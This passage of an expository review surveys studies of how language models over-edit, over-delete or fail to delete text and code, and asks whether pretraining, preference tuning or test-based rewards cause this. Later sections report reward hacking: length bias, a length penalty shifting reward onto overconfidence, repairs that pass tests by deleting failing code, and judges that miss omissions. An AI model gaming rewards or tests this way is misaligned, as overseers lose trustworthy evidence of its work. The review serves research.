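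Of the 26 models, 23 had average scores below 60 when asked for an exact length, while 19 averaged above 90 when given a maximum. The high scores for maximums are less impressive than they look, because a very short text satisfies any maximum. Zhang and colleagues attribute the failures on exact lengths mainly to the models' inability to count accurately the words they had written. Summaries lowered the scores more than any other task, but the texts to summarize were also long, at 10,000 to 15,000 words.

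These models all date from 2025 or earlier, but somewhat newer ones had similar trouble. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four models with downloadable weights summarize 200 Guardian science articles in a tenth of the original length. GPT-OSS-120b's first draft was within 10% of the target length for 60% of the articles, Qwen3-235B's for 50%, Kimi K2's for 20% and GLM-4.5-Air's for 7%.

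A program then counted the words in each draft and prompted the model for another, including how far off the length was. With up to 100 attempts per article, 796 of the 800 summaries met the target, and the other four were within 17% of it. The models could therefore write a summary of the right length when a program did the counting, although this may sometimes have taken many attempts.

*Cost-efficient generative AI summarization for scalable automated essay scoring in educational assessment* (2026) describes a similar remedy. GPT-5 models sometimes exceeded a 512-token limit when summarizing essays, so the system repeats the request with a target 20% lower until the summary fits.

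### A 15-token limit that the prompt didn't mention

*CAVEWOMAN* (Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt, 2026) reports that 99% of outputs exceeded a target of 15 tokens. This does not contradict the evidence that models keep to short limits, because the experiment tested shortened questions. The team removed everything except nouns and numbers from each question, cut what remained to 15 tokens, and asked eight models for an accurate and complete answer.

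An appendix gives 15 tokens as the target for the answer too, but the prompt printed in the paper doesn't include a length limit. A cutoff limited answers to 20 tokens, and they averaged 19.8, so the models were apparently writing answers of ordinary length until they were cut off.

In another part of the experiment, the models got the full question and an instruction to use at most 15 tokens. Their answers averaged 9.9 tokens, which suggests that most met the limit. The paper doesn't give the share of answers over 15 tokens, only the share over 20, which was necessarily zero because of the cutoff. The main difference between the 99% figure and the good results at 50 to 200 words is whether the prompt mentioned a limit.

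Very short answers can be less accurate. On school mathematics problems, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 91.5% when it reasoned in full sentences to 57.5% with a 15-token limit, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell from 97.1% to 38.5%. On yes-or-no questions about a passage, both models did slightly better with the limit. Shortening an answer can therefore remove reasoning that a model needs for a hard question, even though such reasoning is surplus for an easy one.

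Milder shortening did not cause this harm. When the instructions banned only small words such as articles and prepositions, GPT-4o solved 95.6% of the mathematics problems and Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 97.4%.

A request for brevity also shortens only the text that the user sees. GPT-5.4 reasons in hidden text that the user pays for too. With no length limit, its visible answers to the yes-or-no questions averaged about 56 tokens, but the user paid for about 198. Asking for shorter answers therefore did little to reduce the cost.

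### What models leave out of short answers

A model that keeps to a word limit still has to choose what to leave out. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan compared the models' answers with a professional debater's list of the main arguments on each side. Depending on the model, only 13% to 22% of these arguments appeared in at least half of its answers at every limit from 50 to 200 words.

The arguments that models kept in short answers leaned libertarian on social questions and left on economic ones, even after allowing for a slight imbalance in the list. The economic result is less certain because it rests on only nine topics. The longer answers leaned the same way, so shortening probably didn't cause the lean. But a reader of a 50-word answer sees fewer arguments from either side and is less likely to notice what is missing.

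### Simplification: small models delete too much

Someone who simplifies a document can replace rare words, split long sentences, and explain difficult ideas or delete them. Deleting is the easiest of these, and small models do it more than human editors. *Edit Policy-Aligned Text Simplification* (Wu, Arase and Nagata, 2025) compared models' simplifications with professional ones from two collections, OneStopEnglish and Newsela, using a program that sorts edits into types, including deletions, changes of wording and added explanations. The table shows the deletion rates.

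| Who simplified | OneStopEnglish | Newsela |
|---|---|---|
| Human editors | 47.4% | 48.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untuned | 64.8% | 72.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, untuned | 55.5% | 68.3% |
| GPT-5, untuned | 25.7% | 55.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, aligned | 43.0% | 53.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, aligned | 43.8% | 50.3% |

These rates describe the mix of edits, so a rate of 64.8% doesn't mean that Qwen removed 64.8% of the text.

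The Newsela results are especially hard to reconcile with an additive bias. The instructions there emphasized explaining unfamiliar ideas, yet all three untuned models deleted more than the editors and explained less. Explanations made up 16.9% of the editors' edits, 13.3% of GPT-5's and 7.9% of Qwen's.

Models don't always over-delete. On OneStopEnglish, where the instructions favoured simpler wording, GPT-5 deleted only about half as much as the editors and changed wording more often (37.3% of its edits, compared with 26.9% of theirs). On Newsela, a system of several ChatGPT agents, one of which was assigned to explain, added too much. Explanations were 33.6% of its edits, about twice the editors' share, and Wu and colleagues found that many were unnecessary.

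### Training a model to follow an editing policy

Better prompts didn't reliably reduce the deletion. Adding examples to the prompt cut Qwen's deletion rate on OneStopEnglish from 64.8% to 56.9% but raised Llama's from 55.5% to 62.9%. Two rounds of feedback from another model reduced Qwen's rate by only 2.5 points.

Wu and colleagues had more success with training. They wrote an editing policy describing the kinds of edits they wanted. Four models then simplified each document, and one of them, Qwen3-32B, compared the results with an example that followed the policy and picked the best and the worst. The team used about 3,500 of these pairs for preference tuning, which trains a model towards the answers that people, or a model of their judgments, rate higher.

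After the training, both small models had deletion rates within about five percentage points of the editors' on both collections. Qwen had deleted too much on OneStopEnglish before the training, but afterwards it deleted slightly less than the editors. Its score on an automatic measure of simplification quality rose from 41.6 to 53.7, close to GPT-5's 54.7.

The method's main advantage is that it doesn't need a large set of human-written simplifications. Where such a set existed, supervised fine-tuning (further training on examples of the desired output) worked about as well. Both small models reached a deletion rate of 46.2% on Newsela after training on 1,700 professionally edited documents.

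A model can match the editors' deletion rate and still delete the wrong things. Wu and colleagues didn't report how often the models and editors made the same deletions, but they compared wording changes. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement with the editor, the aligned Qwen scored 0.24 and GPT-5 scored 0.27. Some disagreement is inevitable because each document had only one human version for comparison. The right amount of deletion also depends on the reader, and editors cut more for beginners than for advanced learners. No teachers or learners have yet judged the aligned models' work, so it isn't clear that people would find it more useful.

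### Lost facts and invented ones

Deleting too much is most worrying in medical texts. *Automated Feedback Loops to Protect Text Simplification with Generative AI* (Nandiraju, Leroy and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier analysis in which about 21% of ChatGPT's simplifications omitted key facts. It also cites research on hospital discharge summaries, in which models left out important details and added false ones.

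In their own experiment, they tried to put lost information back. They had a 2023 version of GPT-4 simplify 50 texts about rheumatology from the British Medical Journal. A program then listed the medical terms missing from each simplification, and GPT-4 revised it to include some or all of them.

Restoring every missing term brought the texts closest to the originals, with an average similarity of 0.916 out of 1. Restoring the three terms that GPT-4 ranked as most important gave 0.876, and restoring three at random gave 0.863. On a measure of shared words, the random terms scored slightly higher than the ranked ones (0.545 versus 0.536). Nandiraju and colleagues conclude that current tools can find missing terms but can't usefully rank them.

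The experiment doesn't really test that conclusion, because neither measure accounts for importance. A trivial term copied from the original raises the score as much as a vital one, and an unsimplified text would score a perfect 1. Testing the conclusion would require doctors or patients to judge which omissions matter.

A single output can both omit and add information. In *Translate or Simplify First*, Dahan, Toledano and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to simplify an English sentence and then translate it into French. The sentence was about animals that change colour in changing environments, such as ermine and the snowshoe hare, which change with the seasons, and the cephalopod family, which changes much faster.

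The French version leaves out the snowshoe hare. It also names octopuses instead of cephalopods as a whole, and adds that the animals change colour to blend into their surroundings. The explanation is sensible and may help a reader, but the original doesn't give a reason for the colour change.

A word count does not reveal either error. Translated back into English, the output has 21 words and the original has 28, a compression ratio of 0.75, which looks like an ordinary simplification. To find both errors, someone has to check which of the original's facts the output omits and which facts it adds.

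Gemini kept both seasonal animals and the cephalopods when asked to translate and simplify in one step, but it still added that the animals change colour to adapt to their environment. Across nine models, Dahan and colleagues found that one-step requests usually preserved the meaning best but simplified the least. Using two prompts added a risk, because any fact lost in the first step was missing from the text used in the second.

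### Correcting grammar without rewriting

Among prose tasks, grammar correction is the most similar to repairing a bug that has a known small fix. Minimal-edit correction aims to fix clear errors and leave everything else alone, even if it sounds awkward. Fluency correction aims to make the text sound as if a native speaker had written it. Over-correction means making fluency changes when the task calls only for minimal ones.

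Language models are good at fluency correction even without special training, but they tend to over-correct. Staruch, Graliński and Dzienisiewicz (2025), in *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction*, found only one earlier study in which a language model beat other methods on the standard English tests of minimal editing.

Those tests use texts by people learning English, and their scoring treats a wrong correction as worse than a missed error. A learner who sees a correction will probably believe it, so a false one can teach a mistake. The usual score combines precision $P$, the share of the model's changes that are right, with recall $R$, the share of the errors that it fixes:

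$$F_{0.5} = \frac{1.25\,P R}{0.25\,P + R}$$

Suppose a text has four errors. One model makes five changes and three are right, so its precision is 0.6 and its recall is 0.75. Another makes two changes and both are right, so its precision is 1 and its recall is 0.5. Both models score 0.67 on F1, which weights precision and recall equally. But on $F_{0.5}$ the first model scores 0.63 and the second 0.83, even though the second fixed fewer errors.

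Staruch and colleagues tried to get models to make fewer unnecessary changes by altering their training examples. Many earlier systems found too few mistakes, so they were trained only on sentences with errors. The team suspected that modern language models instead need plenty of examples that require no change. They created more of these by using each corrected sentence as both the input and the desired output.

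The table shows how Gemma 2, a Google model with 9 billion parameters, did on the main development set.

| Training examples | Share already correct | Precision | Recall | $F_{0.5}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only sentences with errors | 0% | 60.7 | 58.8 | 60.3 |
| Original mixture | 31% to 35% | 69.0 | 57.1 | 66.2 |
| Mixture with added correct sentences | About 60% | 71.4 | 53.4 | 66.9 |

Most of the gain came from keeping the correct sentences already in the data. Adding more correct sentences raised precision by another 2.4 points but lowered recall by 3.7, so the overall score barely changed. A model that learns to leave more sentences unchanged will also miss more errors. Similarly, agents that abstained more on fixed bugs also abstained more on half-fixed ones.

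The team also tried training on the faulty sentences first and then, more gently, on the correct ones. The strength of the second stage controls the balance between precision and recall, though small adjustments have large effects. This method set a new record for a single model on the field's standard test.

Staruch and colleagues describe three other attempts by researchers to control over-correction. One changes how the model chooses its words, which makes it slower. Another, for Chinese, uses a second model to filter out changes that go beyond minimal ones. The third uses preference tuning on individual edits. Changing the training data has the advantage of adding no extra steps when the trained model corrects a text.

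### An accidental test of restraint

Staruch and colleagues found over-editing by accident while preparing their data. The corrected sentences had extra spaces around punctuation, so they asked Llama 3.1 70B to fix only the spacing. In 6.2% to 8.4% of the sentences, depending on the dataset, the model also changed something else.

These changes went beyond the task, but most were improvements. The team checked all 284 altered sentences in one dataset and a sample of 284 from each of the other two. Depending on the dataset, 72% to 81% of them contained errors the human annotators had missed. Another 3% to 12% of the changes were optional, and 10% to 13% failed to fix an error or introduced a new one.

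Between 47% and 61% of the model's changes inserted something missing, and 7% to 13% removed something unnecessary. This difference may reflect a bias toward adding text, or it may reflect the errors that human annotators overlook most often, such as missing commas. To tell which, we would need to know how many unnecessary words were left in the sentences.

The result also complicates the scoring of grammar correction. Staruch and colleagues estimate that at least 5% to 6% of the human corrections in these datasets are wrong or incomplete. If a test set has similar faults, a model that fixes an error the annotator missed gets a lower precision score, and some edits that look like over-correction are valid.

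### Damage over many edits

The edits described so far are made once, but people often give a model the same document repeatedly. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) tested repeated editing in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*. Their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, has 310 sets of real documents and editing tasks from 52 fields, including accounting, recipes and music notation.

Every task comes with its reverse. In one, the model splits an organization's accounts into separate files by type of expense, then merges them back into a single file in date order. If it makes no mistakes, the result is equivalent to the original, so the researchers can check it against the original instead of a human-written answer. They ran ten round trips in a row, or 20 edits, and gave the model no memory of earlier ones.

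Each field has its own program, which compares the final document with the original and gives a score of up to 100. For a recipe, the program checks the ingredients, steps and tips. Changing 200 grams of butter to 800 grams lowers the score, but changing it to 0.2 kilograms doesn't.

| Model | Score after 2 edits | Score after 20 edits | Runs with a sudden large loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 | 38.1% |
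| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 73.1 | 49.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 | 55.2% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 48.3 | 71.5% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 14.7 | 96.4% |

The top three models lost an average of 25% of the content, and the average across all 19 models was 50%. Sudden drops of at least 10 points in one round trip accounted for at least 80% of every model's total loss. A user who checked a few edits and found them perfect could therefore still get a badly damaged document later.

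Python was the only field in which most models kept at least 98% of the content. Models did worst on natural-language documents with little repetition, which describes most ordinary prose.

### Deletion or alteration?

To separate deletion from alteration, Laban and colleagues counted the parts of each document, such as the ingredients and steps of a recipe. Let $n_0$ be the number of parts in the original, $n$ the number in the model's version and $s$ the score on a scale from 0 to 1. Then

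$$\text{coverage} = \min\!\left(\frac{n}{n_0},\,1\right), \qquad \text{deletion} = 1 - \text{coverage}, \qquad \text{alteration} = \text{coverage} - s.$$

If a model returns 18 of a recipe's 20 parts and the result scores 0.7, deletion accounts for 0.1 of the 0.3 points lost and alteration for the other 0.2.

In the 38 fields where such counts make sense, deletion caused 70% to 73% of the loss for GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, the two weakest models. It caused only 22% to 27% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, stronger models whose losses came mostly from content they kept but got wrong.

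Stronger models don't necessarily alter documents more than weak ones do. If the same shares hold across the whole benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 lost about 6 or 7 points to deletion and 20 to alteration, while GPT-4o lost about 60 to deletion and 25 to alteration. On this rough estimate, deletion accounts for most of the difference between the two models. The errors that remain in stronger models are harder to find, because a wrong number is less obvious than a missing page.

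The method probably understates deletion. If a model drops two ingredients and invents two others, the count stays the same and the whole loss is classed as alteration. The team also labelled individual failures by type, and the models differed less by that measure. Deletion made up 28% of the failures for Claude Opus 4.6 and 43% for GPT-4o. Weaker models deleted more by both methods, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

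### How far the result applies

The 25% figure depends on the conditions of the test. GPT-5.4 finished with 91.4 points on documents of about 1,000 tokens but 59.9 on documents of about 10,000. Each model also received files on the same subject that it didn't need, and without them GPT-5.4's score rose from 71.5 to 77.8. The tasks were also demanding. They often involved reorganizing a whole document, and few people do that 20 times in a row.

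However, the test may be too lenient on incomplete edits, which are usually easier to reverse. The model carried out only part of the instruction in about a sixth of the edits.

Models in the main test had to write out the whole document each time. Four GPT models were also tested with tools for reading files and running code, which let a model change one line and leave the rest untouched. They scored an average of 6 points lower with the tools. The tools were basic, and the models still wrote out many of the files themselves, so a better coding agent might do well.

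The newest model in the study, GPT-5.4, dates from March 2026. The version of GPT-4o that scored 14.7 in the same test is only 16 months older, so today's models may well lose less.

### Why the direction of error varies

In text, models remove too much on some tasks and add too much on others, and sometimes the same model does both. GPT-5 deleted less than human editors on one collection and more on another. GPT-4o lost most of the content of long-edited documents but lengthened nearly every summary in the choice experiments, so a general preference for adding can't explain both results.

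The way a model delivers its work may partly explain why inattention leaves old code in place but removes facts from prose. A coding agent submits a patch, so any line it doesn't mention stays in the program, whereas a model that simplifies a document usually rewrites the whole text and loses any fact it doesn't repeat.

This can't be the whole explanation, because in the experiments on small bugs models also wrote out whole functions and still added a good deal to them. The request also matters, since asking a model to "simplify" encourages cutting and asking it to "improve" encourages adding, while a bug report encourages neither. To separate the two effects, an experiment would have to give models the same documents and requests, but ask for a patch in some runs and a complete new text in others.

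## Do pretraining and preference tuning cause the imbalance?

Output formats and the wording of requests explain some of these errors, but a model's training determines how it responds to both. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text and code. Developers then usually train it on examples of good answers, tune it towards answers that people rate higher, and give it tasks that a program can check, such as repairing code so that it passes tests.

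Any of these stages could teach a model to add too much or delete too little. The most direct evidence is about the last stage. Researchers measured the same models before and after training that rewarded only correct repairs, and the models made larger edits afterwards, though not necessarily by adding. The evidence about the other stages is indirect, and some of it conflicts with the idea of a general bias toward adding.

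### English links improvement with addition

Models might learn the bias from human writing. In *More is better*, the linguist Bodo Winter and his co-authors looked for it in a large collection of American English. "Add" appeared 200 times as often as "subtract", "increase" about seven times as often as "decrease", and "more" 2.4 times as often as "less". The first figure overstates the difference because people usually say "remove" or "cut" instead of "subtract".

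The team also used word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent a word by the contexts it appears in, to compare 20 verbs for changing and improving things. All 20, including "revise" and "improve", were closer to "add" and "increase" than to "subtract" and "decrease". English verbs in general show this tendency, but on average it was stronger in the verbs for changing things than in 81% of a sample of 8,813 verbs, and stronger in the verbs for improving things than in 86%. Some of the verbs for improving things, such as "augment" and "embellish", nearly mean "add".

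In the University of Birmingham's *English language pushes everyone*, Winter says that asking people in a meeting how to improve something already hints that they should add to it.

The team then tested OpenAI's GPT-3 on sentences such as "I suggest we improve this by", and compared the probabilities of "adding" and "removing" as the next word. On average, "adding" was about 3 times as likely as "removing" after verbs for changing things, and about 14 times as likely after verbs for improving things. The increase from 3 to 14 is better evidence than either number alone, because "adding" may be the more common word. But OpenAI had already trained this version of GPT-3 to follow instructions, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining.

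These associations probably affect models' behavior, since GPT-4 lengthened more summaries in the choice experiments when told to "improve" them than when told to "edit" them. But they can't explain why models miss deletions they are explicitly asked to make.

All of this evidence is in English, and Winter's team leaves open whether other languages have the same bias. The wording explanation could be tested in a language that links improvement with addition less strongly, if one exists. A model should add less when people write to it in that language. If it adds just as much, the explanation is probably wrong.

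### Training data contain more adding than deleting

A finished file contains only the lines its writer kept. If a model were trained only on finished files, its training data would contain many examples of writing but no record of deletion, apart from the occasional comment about removed code.

Some developers also train models on commits, which do record deletions. *Seed-Coder* (2025) describes a model whose pretraining included 74 million commits from 140,000 projects, or about 100 billion tokens. For each one, the model got the commit message and parts of the old project and had to predict which files changed and how. Its training data must have included very many deletions.

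Additions are still more common in data of this kind. In *How Should Diffusion Language Models Edit Code?*, Tao, Liu and colleagues (2026) analysed 20,602 Python edits from EditPackFT, a public training set that pairs edits with instructions. Of these, 24.2% only inserted tokens and 4.8% only deleted them. The average edit inserted 36.4 tokens and deleted 6.9. While 84.6% of the edits inserted some tokens, 36.9% deleted any without replacing them.

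This imbalance in the data accurately reflects how most software projects grow. A model trained on them would tend to favor additions when a request is unclear, and that would often be correct. This tendency is a bias only if the model still favors additions when the code or the request requires a deletion.

Ebrahimi and colleagues suspect that the imbalance persists. They hypothesize that training on code doesn't teach models well enough when to delete or where to stop. In a pilot experiment, adding deletion examples to a small model's training reduced incomplete deletion. This result fits the hypothesis but doesn't prove it, because extra practice improves most skills, whatever made them weak. A stronger test would be to train several models from scratch on data that differ only in the share of deletions.

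### How a model deletes, token by token

A model writes one token after another and cannot directly remove text, so how it deletes depends on the format of its output. In the earlier greeting function example, the developer fixed the function by deleting the line `name = name.title()`.

If the model rewrites the whole file, it deletes the line by skipping it. It copies the first line of the function and then writes the `return` line where the original had `name = name.title()`. At almost every other point in the file, the right next token is the next one in the original. If the model's predictions don't clearly favor skipping the line, it may therefore continue copying. It may also copy from the wrong place and omit something by accident.

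In the search-and-replace format, which many coding agents use, the model quotes the old text exactly and writes the replacement. To delete a line, it quotes that line and leaves the replacement empty. In a diff, another common format, it writes the line with a minus sign in front. Other formats let the model delete lines by number.

To delete a 200-line function by search and replace, a model may have to copy out all 200 lines, while adding a guard around the function takes a line or two. This could make models more likely to add guards, although that is a conjecture. Specifying line numbers instead would require less output, but *SWE-Tester* (2026) chose search and replace partly because models often get exact line numbers wrong. *To Diff or Not to Diff?* (2026) argues that rewriting a whole file is more natural for models, and that ordinary diffs use fewer tokens but often make the edits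 less accurate.

Tao and colleagues' experiments suggest that choosing where to edit is a large part of the difficulty. They studied diffusion language models, which fill in blanks in any order instead of writing from left to right. They trained versions of one model to use different editing formats, then gave them 210 requests to edit Python programs. The version that used search and replace solved 23.3% of the tasks, while the version that rewrote the whole file solved 11.4%. The training differed somewhat between formats, so the comparison isn't exact.

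In 142 of the tasks, the developer had changed more than one place. A version of the model that fills in blanks solved 25.4% of these tasks when the researchers marked the right places, and 10.6% when the search-and-replace version chose the places. The search-and-replace version found every necessary place in only 31 of the 142 tasks, and in 45 it proposed just one edit.

The boundaries of the blanks also mattered. Leaving out one necessary blank cut success from 25.4% to 6.3%. Making every blank one line too wide cut it to 7.7%, because the model then had to reproduce code that was already correct. Similarly, on CanItDelete, most models improved a lot only when given the exact lines to delete. A model that can't locate where an edit belongs will leave old code in place even if it has no bias toward keeping it.

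Tao and colleagues' scores combine all kinds of edits, so they don't show whether deletions are harder to locate than additions. Ordinary models may also respond differently to each format.

### Missing text is hard to notice

A model that checks its own work may be worse at noticing what it removed than what it added. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave 14 models a document and a copy with about a tenth of the lines or numbers removed, and asked them to list what was missing. The documents were poems, number sequences, and the changed lines from pull requests.

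Gemini 2.5 Flash was best at finding removed lines, with an average F1 score of 71.2%. On pull requests, no model scored above 40%. Finding added lines was much easier. When the researchers inserted sentences from Harry Potter instead of removing lines, the three models they tested scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on pull requests. Harry Potter sentences stand out in a pull request, which may explain part of the difference.

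Fu and colleagues suggest that the problem lies in attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier text. Attention finds relevant tokens by matching their "keys", and a missing line has no tokens and therefore no keys. When the researchers marked each gap, scores rose by an average of 35.7%. Extended reasoning raised scores by only 7.9% and used an average of about 8,000 extra tokens, more than the task itself contained.

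All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may do better. A coding agent can also run an ordinary program that compares two versions of a file and lists every removed line, which gives the agent the kind of marker that helped in the experiment.

In any case, this weakness explains over-deletion better than it explains missed deletions. A model that drops the snowshoe hare from a text about animals may not notice that it's missing, but an obsolete function that the model failed to delete is still in the code, where the model can find it.

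The same weakness could affect training when a model does the grading. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) studied models that look for errors in AI-written medical notes. When a panel checked the candidate errors, 32.2% of the wrong doses survived the check, but only 6.1% of the omissions did. A judge has no text to cite for an omission. If such a judge supplied the reward in training, a model could leave things out with little risk of penalty. That would encourage deletion, the opposite of what people usually expect from preference tuning.

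### How a reward model learns that longer is better

Preference tuning usually begins with pairs of answers to the same question. People, or another model, choose the better answer in each pair. Developers then train a reward model to give each answer a score $r$ that predicts these choices:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the predicted chance that people prefer A is about 73%. The developers then train the language model to write answers that score highly, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

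If people choose the longer answer in 60% of pairs because longer answers tend to contain more useful information, length helps the reward model predict their choices. The reward model may then learn to reward length itself. During tuning, the language model can score higher by writing more, even when the extra text is useless.

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, attribute this to the reward model compressing the many qualities people care about into one number. That number still reflects simple features such as length, and it's easier for a model to write more than to reason better.

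The problem is well documented in older systems. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) cites 2024 work by Singhal and colleagues and by Park and colleagues, which linked higher rewards to longer answers and found that the tuned models became wordier. This happened both with separate reward models and with direct preference optimization, which trains the language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

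Tuning data can also be long because hard questions need longer answers. *PiKa* (Yin, Liang and colleagues, 2025) built a set of 30,000 difficult questions, had GPT-4o write several answers to each, and kept the answer that a reward model scored highest. The chosen answers averaged 5,305 characters, which the paper presents as a strength. Because the questions were hard, this length doesn't show that the reward model preferred long answers. A model trained on this set also beat the official version of Llama 3 8B in a comparison that adjusted for length, so the extra text wasn't all padding. But training on thousands of long answers may teach a model to write long answers to easy questions.

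### Newer reward models can penalize length

Length bias in reward models has changed. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a correct answer, an incorrect answer of similar length, and a wordier version of the correct answer. The first two averaged under 190 words each, and the wordier version averaged 477. A reward model that ignores length should choose the correct answer over the incorrect one equally often, whether the correct answer is short or long.

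None of the five passed this test. The oldest type of reward model usually picked the wordy correct answer over the incorrect one, but it did no better than chance when the two answers were similar in length, so it was apparently rewarding length rather than correct mathematics.

Several newer reward models favored short answers instead. They picked the correct answer more often when it was concise, and sometimes preferred a shorter incorrect answer to a long correct one. Their developers had chosen the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can overcorrect.

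This makes length bias a less convincing explanation for what current models do, though leading laboratories mostly keep their reward models private. Length bias never fully explained the behavior of older models either. GPT-3.5 Turbo had gone through preference tuning, yet it wrote the least unnecessary text of the 76 models on YapBench.

Removing a preference for length can also create other problems. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B with one of the newer reward models and subtracted a penalty for every token:

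$$\text{adjusted reward} = r - \lambda \times \frac{\text{number of tokens}}{100}$$

With $\lambda = 4$, for example, a 300-token answer loses 12 points. The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the model also became overconfident and got fewer open-ended factual questions right. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. With no penalty, neither confidence nor accuracy changed, so the penalty must have caused both the overconfidence and the drop in accuracy.

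The researchers call this bias substitution. Once the model can no longer gain reward through length, training pushes it towards another feature that the reward model scores highly, in this case confidence. A simpler explanation for part of the result may be that expressions of doubt and reasoning both take up words, so a model under pressure to be brief cuts both.

A shorter answer isn't necessarily better edited. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published attempts to correct biases in preference tuning and found that none came with enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without creating another.

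These experiments measured answers to questions, not edits. A preference for long answers could easily teach a model to lengthen a summary, but it's less clear that it would teach a model to keep an obsolete line of code. Researchers could test this by giving reward models pairs of working patches, one that deletes the old code and one that puts a guard around it. If the reward models don't score the guarded patch higher, preference tuning probably doesn't teach models to write guards.

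### When the only reward is a correct repair

Reinforcement learning on code usually rewards a model for passing tests. *QiMeng-PRepair* examined what happens when that is the only reward. It trained two small models, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B and 7B, to repair programs in Python and in Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. The models had created the bugs themselves by damaging working programs. In each round, a model wrote several repairs of the same program, and training made it more likely to write repairs like the correct ones.

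The team measured edit cost, the number of lines a repair inserts, deletes or replaces, divided by the length of the faulty program. As training went on, the models repaired more programs, but the edit cost also rose and eventually exceeded 0.6, which means changing more than 12 lines of a 20-line program.

The table shows how the models did on separate test programs before and after this training. A repair counts as small if it's correct and changes no more lines than the known fix.

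| Model and language | Correct repairs, before | Correct repairs, after | Small correct repairs, before | Small correct repairs, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, Python | 53.8% | 80.5% | 33.7% | 34.3% |
| 7B, Python | 86.3% | 89.8% | 60.7% | 47.4% |
| 3B, Verilog | 45.9% | 47.9% | 34.1% | 18.6% |
| 7B, Verilog | 57.4% | 68.4% | 36.7% | 8.5% |

The 7B model's Verilog repairs changed the most. Before the training, 64% of its correct repairs were small, and afterwards only 12% were.

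A reward for correctness doesn't obviously favour large edits, since a small correct repair gets the same reward as a large one. The large edits probably arise because a small model sometimes finds it easier to solve the whole problem again than to find the bug. If rewriting succeeds more often, training will reinforce it. The team interprets the results in much this way but didn't test the explanation separately.

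The models also kept rewriting programs when it didn't help. After one model was trained only on Python, its correct Verilog repairs fell from 57.1% to 48.8%, and its small correct repairs fell from 36.4% to 10.9%. If the model had rewritten programs only where rewriting worked better, its success on Verilog should not have dropped.

This is good evidence that one kind of training can cause over-editing, but not that it causes an additive bias, because edit cost counts insertions and deletions alike. In the paper's main example, a rounding function rounded halves in the wrong direction, and swapping two operations would have fixed it. The trained model instead deleted too much working code, replacing the function with one about half as long. The new version rounded −14.5 to −14 instead of −15 and no longer handled empty input.

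The models are also much smaller than those in commercial coding agents, and the programs are short. Laboratories may reward things besides passing tests, such as a reviewer's judgment, and that could reduce the effect.

### Why passing tests gives little reason to delete

The same kind of reward could also lead to missed deletions. Suppose a model has fixed a bug and has to decide whether to delete some code that now looks obsolete. Let $q$ be the chance that leaving the code in makes a test fail, and $p$ the chance that deleting it does, perhaps because another file still uses it. If the reward is 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise, then

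$$\text{expected reward for keeping} = 1 - q, \qquad \text{expected reward for deleting} = 1 - p.$$

The model gets no reward for leaving the project tidier, so deleting the code raises its average reward only if $p$ is smaller than $q$. Leftover code rarely makes a test fail, so $q$ is usually close to zero. If $q$ is 1% and $p$ is 5%, for example, the average reward is 0.99 for keeping the code and 0.95 for deleting it.

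Many patches that passed the original tests failed once the researchers added removal checks, which fits this argument. But the argument is still a conjecture about how the models learned to keep old code. Researchers could test it by training two copies of a model on the same repairs, with removal checks for only one. If both copies then deleted old code equally often, the reward would not be the main cause.

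Weak tests can also reward too much deletion. Ebrahimi and colleagues cite older research on Kali, a repair program that only removes functionality. Some of its patches pass the tests without repairing the fault, because removing the code that fails also removes the failure. Training on tests can therefore teach a model to keep code or to delete it, depending on what the tests cover.

### Could training against destructive actions discourage deletion?

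An agent that can run commands can permanently erase files or databases, so developers have good reason to train agents to avoid doing so. A model might generalize from this training and become reluctant to delete anything, even obsolete lines in a file whose earlier versions are saved. This is a conjecture, and the studies of missed deletions don't test it.

If the idea is right, the reluctance should be strongest for whole files and weakest for single lines, and it should shrink when the instructions mention that a backup exists. A laboratory could also run a deletion benchmark before and after this part of a model's training. If the score didn't change, that would be strong evidence against the idea.

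Existing results give little support to the idea that safety training makes models reluctant to delete. On CanItDelete, OpenAI's newer models left far fewer deletions incomplete than its older ones. We would expect them to leave more incomplete if safety training had made models increasingly reluctant to delete as agents became more common. Claude models also removed too much when they pruned logging and reviewed pull requests. Safety training might still discourage some deletions, such as removing old code that other people may depend on.

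### What a comparison of training stages could settle

The prompting experiments showed that models often over-edit by default even though they can make smaller edits. Either pretraining or tuning could have set that default, and the experiments don't show which did.

A cause that always pushes models towards adding text also can't explain why they delete too much when simplifying text and on CanItDelete. Causes that depend on the task, such as the output format or what the tests reward, can explain this.

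To separate the causes, researchers could compare versions of one model saved after each stage of training. Some open models, such as Olmo 3, are released with these versions. A model that has only been pretrained doesn't reliably follow instructions, so asking it to edit a file would be an unfair test. But researchers can show it the bug report, the old file and the start of the corrected file, and measure which continuation it gives the highest probability.

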